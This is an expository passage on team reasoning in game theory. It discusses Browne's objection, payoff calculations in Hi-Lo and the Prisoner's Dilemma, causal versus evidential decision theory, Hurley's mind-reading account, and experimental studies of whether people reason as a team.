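In *Why Should We Team Reason?* (2018), Katharine Browne takes up Hurley's suggestion and asks what an individual would gain by becoming a team reasoner. Doing your part for the team is worthwhile only if your partner is likely to do theirs, since otherwise you may end up with nothing. You therefore need some assurance that they will, but Browne objects that this assurance makes team reasoning unnecessary in Hi-Lo and worse for you than individual reasoning in the Dilemma.

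Let p be the probability that your partner plays Hi. Playing Hi is worth 2p to you and playing Lo is worth 1 − p, so Hi is better whenever p is greater than 1/3. If p is 0.9, Hi is worth 1.8 and Lo is worth 0.1, so you will play Hi even if you reason as an individual. If p is 0.2, Hi is worth 0.4 and Lo is worth 0.8, so a team reasoner who plays Hi does worse than an individual who plays Lo. Becoming a team reasoner therefore either doesn't change what you do or makes you worse off.

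In the Dilemma, let p be the probability that your partner cooperates. Cooperating is worth 2p, and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so cooperating gets you 1 less in expectation, whatever p is. If you are certain that your partner will cooperate, you don't risk getting 0 by cooperating, but you would still get 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating.

Sugden could reply that team reasoning is for mutual benefit. Each player can guarantee a payoff of only 1 alone, but both get 2 if they cooperate. That is a good reason for two people to want both of them to be team reasoners. But Browne is asking about one person's decision, and if your partner is going to cooperate anyway, you get 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating.

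A better reply, at least for Hi-Lo, is to ask where the assurance comes from. If one of you knows that the other is a team reasoner, they can expect the other to play Hi and so play Hi as an individual. But if neither of you is a team reasoner, and both of you know it, neither has this reason to expect Hi. So Browne's argument shows that you don't need to be a team reasoner if your partner is one, but not that you could both manage without team reasoning, unless something else, such as a convention, gives you a reason to expect Hi.

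Browne also points out that even if situations trigger frames, as Bacharach says, we can still ask how well a frame serves its holder's ends, as with the walker who saw strangers as threats. Suppose nine partners in ten play Hi in Hi-Lo. Someone who doesn't think of "we" and picks a strategy at random averages 0.95, while someone who thinks of "we" plays Hi and averages 1.8. A person who always thinks of "we" therefore gains 0.85 in each game of Hi-Lo and loses 1 in each Dilemma, so they do better overall if more than about 54% of the games are Hi-Lo. Someone who already knows that most partners play Hi gains nothing from the frame in Hi-Lo and still loses 1 in each Dilemma.

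These figures include only the individual's payoff. For the pair, thinking as "we" is better in the Dilemma too, because one player's cooperation raises the pair's average payoff by 0.5 whatever the other does. Anyone assessing the frame therefore has to decide whether to judge it by the individual's ends or the pair's.

### When your partner responds to the frame

Browne's calculation, like Pacherie's argument, keeps your partner's behaviour the same whether or not you think as "we". But people often treat those who seem to be on their side differently. Suppose your partner in the Dilemma cooperates with probability r if you adopt "we" and with probability s if you don't. If you adopt it, you cooperate, which is worth 2r. If you don't, you defect, which is worth 3s + (1 − s), or 1 + 2s. Adopting "we" is therefore better for you if

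2r > 1 + 2s

which is true when r exceeds s by more than 1/2.

| r | s | Adopt "we" and cooperate | Don't adopt it, and defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The first row is Browne's case, in which your partner doesn't respond and you lose 1. In the last two rows, even someone who cares only about their own payoff has a reason to adopt "we" reasoning, if they can.

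If r is 0.9, you would do best to convince your partner that you think as "we" and then defect, which is worth 1 + (2 × 0.9) = 2.8. Someone who adopted the frame for its effects, and then reconsidered as an individual before acting, would do this. So adopting "we" is worthwhile only if it really leads you to cooperate and your partner can tell it from a pretence.

Hi-Lo has no such temptation. A partner who sees that you have adopted "we" knows that you will play Hi and so has reason to play Hi too, which gets you 2. Browne says this assurance makes team reasoning unnecessary, but here it results from adopting team reasoning. Announcing "I'm going to play Hi" would work equally well, though. Your partner could believe you, because if you were planning to play Lo, you would want them to play Lo too. Announcing that you will cooperate is less convincing in the Dilemma, because you want your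 partner to cooperate whatever you intend to do.

### Causes and signs of cooperation

Causal and evidential decision theory interpret r and s differently. In causal decision theory, r is the probability that your partner would cooperate if you adopted the "we" frame, and s is the probability that they would cooperate if you didn't. These differ only if your adopting the frame influences your partner. In evidential decision theory, r and s are the probabilities that your partner cooperates given that you adopt the frame and given that you don't, so they can differ just because your choice is evidence about your partner's.

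Suppose you and your partner are so alike that you usually make the same choice, although neither can observe the other. You might put r at 0.8 and s at 0.2. An evidential decision theorist would value adopting "we" at 1.6 and not adopting it at 1.4, so they would adopt it. A causal decision theorist would say that your partner's choice doesn't depend on yours, and would use your overall probability that your partner cooperates. If that probability is 0.5, adopting "we" is worth 1 and not adopting it is worth 2, so they would not adopt it.

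Gold and Colman note that most decision theorists take the causal side. These theorists hold that if your inclination to defect suggests that your similar partner will defect too, cooperating won't change that. Psychologists who defend "social projection theory" think that people expect others to choose as they do, which might explain some cooperation without showing that it is rational. The evidential argument also gives little support to reasoning as "we". If your cooperating is a sign that your partner will cooperate, you can use that fact while asking only "What should I do?"

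The two theories agree when your partner notices how you are thinking and then decides. They can disagree again if your partner noticed long ago. Suppose an old friend knows your character well and settled on a strategy yesterday. Being the kind of person who thinks as "we" may have caused your friend to cooperate, so causal decision theory can recommend becoming that kind of person if you have the chance early enough. But it can't recommend adopting "we" today to influence your friend's choice, because your friend has already made it.

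### Reading a partner's mind

Hurley's *Rational Agency, Cooperation and Mind-Reading* (2005) connects acting as a group with people's ability to work out what others think and intend. Suppose your partner judges correctly, with probability a, whether you have adopted "we", and cooperates if and only if they conclude that you have. Then r is a and s is 1 − a, so adopting "we" is worth more than not adopting it if a is greater than 3/4. If your partner is right 90% of the time, adopting it is worth 1.8 and not adopting it is worth 1.2.

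The standard is higher if some people defect regardless. If only a proportion q of partners respond in this way, r exceeds s by q(2a − 1). With a at 0.9, more than 62.5% of partners have to be responsive for adopting "we" to leave you better off. If only half are, it can't, however accurately they read you.

You may be able to read your partner as well. Suppose that both players read each other perfectly, and that adopting "we" means cooperating only with someone who has also adopted it, as in Sugden's version. The choice between the two questions then has these payoffs:

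| | Partner adopts "we" | Partner adopts "I" |
|---|---|---|
| You adopt "we" | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| You adopt "I" | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

These payoffs are no longer those of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Adopting "we" is never worse for you and is better if your partner adopts it too, so Pacherie's regress doesn't arise. An individual can ask "Which question should I ask?" and conclude that it is "What should we do?" If mind-reading is imperfect, you will sometimes cooperate with a defector, and the advantage of adopting "we" shrinks or disappears.

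Nobody has to do this calculation for the result to hold. Karpus and Gold explain that Hurley judged rationality by patterns of behaviour, not by the reasoning that produces them, so a crude rule such as "cooperate with people who seem cooperative" could count as rational if it served the agent well. This approach suits frames because people mostly don't choose them. It also makes Hurley's proposal more useful for assessing people from outside than for advising someone who will play a single game with an anonymous stranger.

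### Experiments on thinking as a group

Ordinary Hi-Lo is a poor test of whether people reason as a team, because other theories also predict that they will play Hi. According to cognitive hierarchy theory, for example, the simplest players choose at random, slightly more sophisticated players choose Hi because it is the best response to a random player, and so on.

Researchers therefore use games in which the theories disagree. In an example of such a game, you and a partner each see six cards, five worth 10 points and one worth 9, and you score only if you both pick the same card. The cards are in a different order for each of you, so you have no shared way to tell the tens apart. The best response to a random player is to pick a ten. But if you both pick a ten, you have only a one in five chance of matching, which is worth 2 points on average, whereas you are certain to get 9 if you both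 pick the nine. A team reasoner should therefore pick the nine.

The results are mixed. Karpus and Gold review two experiments by Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues, in which team reasoning fitted players' choices better in Amsterdam and cognitive hierarchy theory fitted them better in Nottingham. In a 2013 experiment by Marco Faillo and colleagues, team reasoning predicted the most popular choice in 7 of 11 games. When two options gave the players unequal payoffs of 9 and 10, and a third gave them 9 each, 74% chose the third. But when the first two gave both players 10, only 18% chose the third, although it was still the only one they could be sure of matching on. Perhaps these players thought as a team but didn't account for the chance of a mismatch.

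In 2008, Andrew Colman and colleagues tested five games more like the Prisoner's Dilemma, each with a single equilibrium and another outcome that was better for both players. In four of the games, slightly more than half of the participants chose the strategy that was best for the pair, and in the fifth, 86% did. These results fit team reasoning, but participants could have made the same choices for other reasons.

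Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022), in *Testing team reasoning*, looked for more direct evidence by measuring how closely players identified with their partners. Participants chose from pictures of two circles, standing for themselves and their partner, that overlapped to different degrees. In the first experiment, 632 students played ten card games online with strangers. To encourage half of them to think as "we", the researchers had them count words such as "our" in a passage, paired them with someone of the same nationality and political preference, and had each pair share the result of a lottery. The others counted words such as "their" and had separate lotteries.

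The treatment had no detectable effect. The average closeness rating was 3.28 in the "we" group and 3.12 in the other group, and participants made an average of 4.82 and 4.94 choices out of ten, respectively, that fitted team reasoning. Across both groups, people who felt closer to their partner made more of these choices, but the correlation was only 0.18, so closeness accounted for about 3% of the variation. Since participants rated their closeness after playing, the study can't show that feeling close led them to reason as a team.

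In the second experiment, 220 people came to a laboratory with a friend and played 20 card games, either with that friend or with a stranger. Friends rated their closeness much higher than strangers did (4.53 against 2.20 on average), but made only slightly more choices that fitted team reasoning (10.04 against 9.63). Closeness again correlated with team reasoning among strangers (0.25), but much less so among friends (0.07). When the researchers grouped participants by their pattern of choices, 46% of those playing with strangers fell into the team-reasoning group, compared with 21% of those playing with friends.

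This is a problem for the simple view that feeling part of a group triggers team reasoning, because friends should then have done more of it. Thom and colleagues suggest that friends tried to predict each other instead. Predicting a partner is a way of answering "What should I do?", and Browne would expect it from people who think they already know what their partner will do. It didn't help the friends, who matched on an average of 4.6 games out of 20, compared with 5.2 for strangers. Friends' ideas of how their partners approached the game were also not positively related to how the partners said they had approached it.
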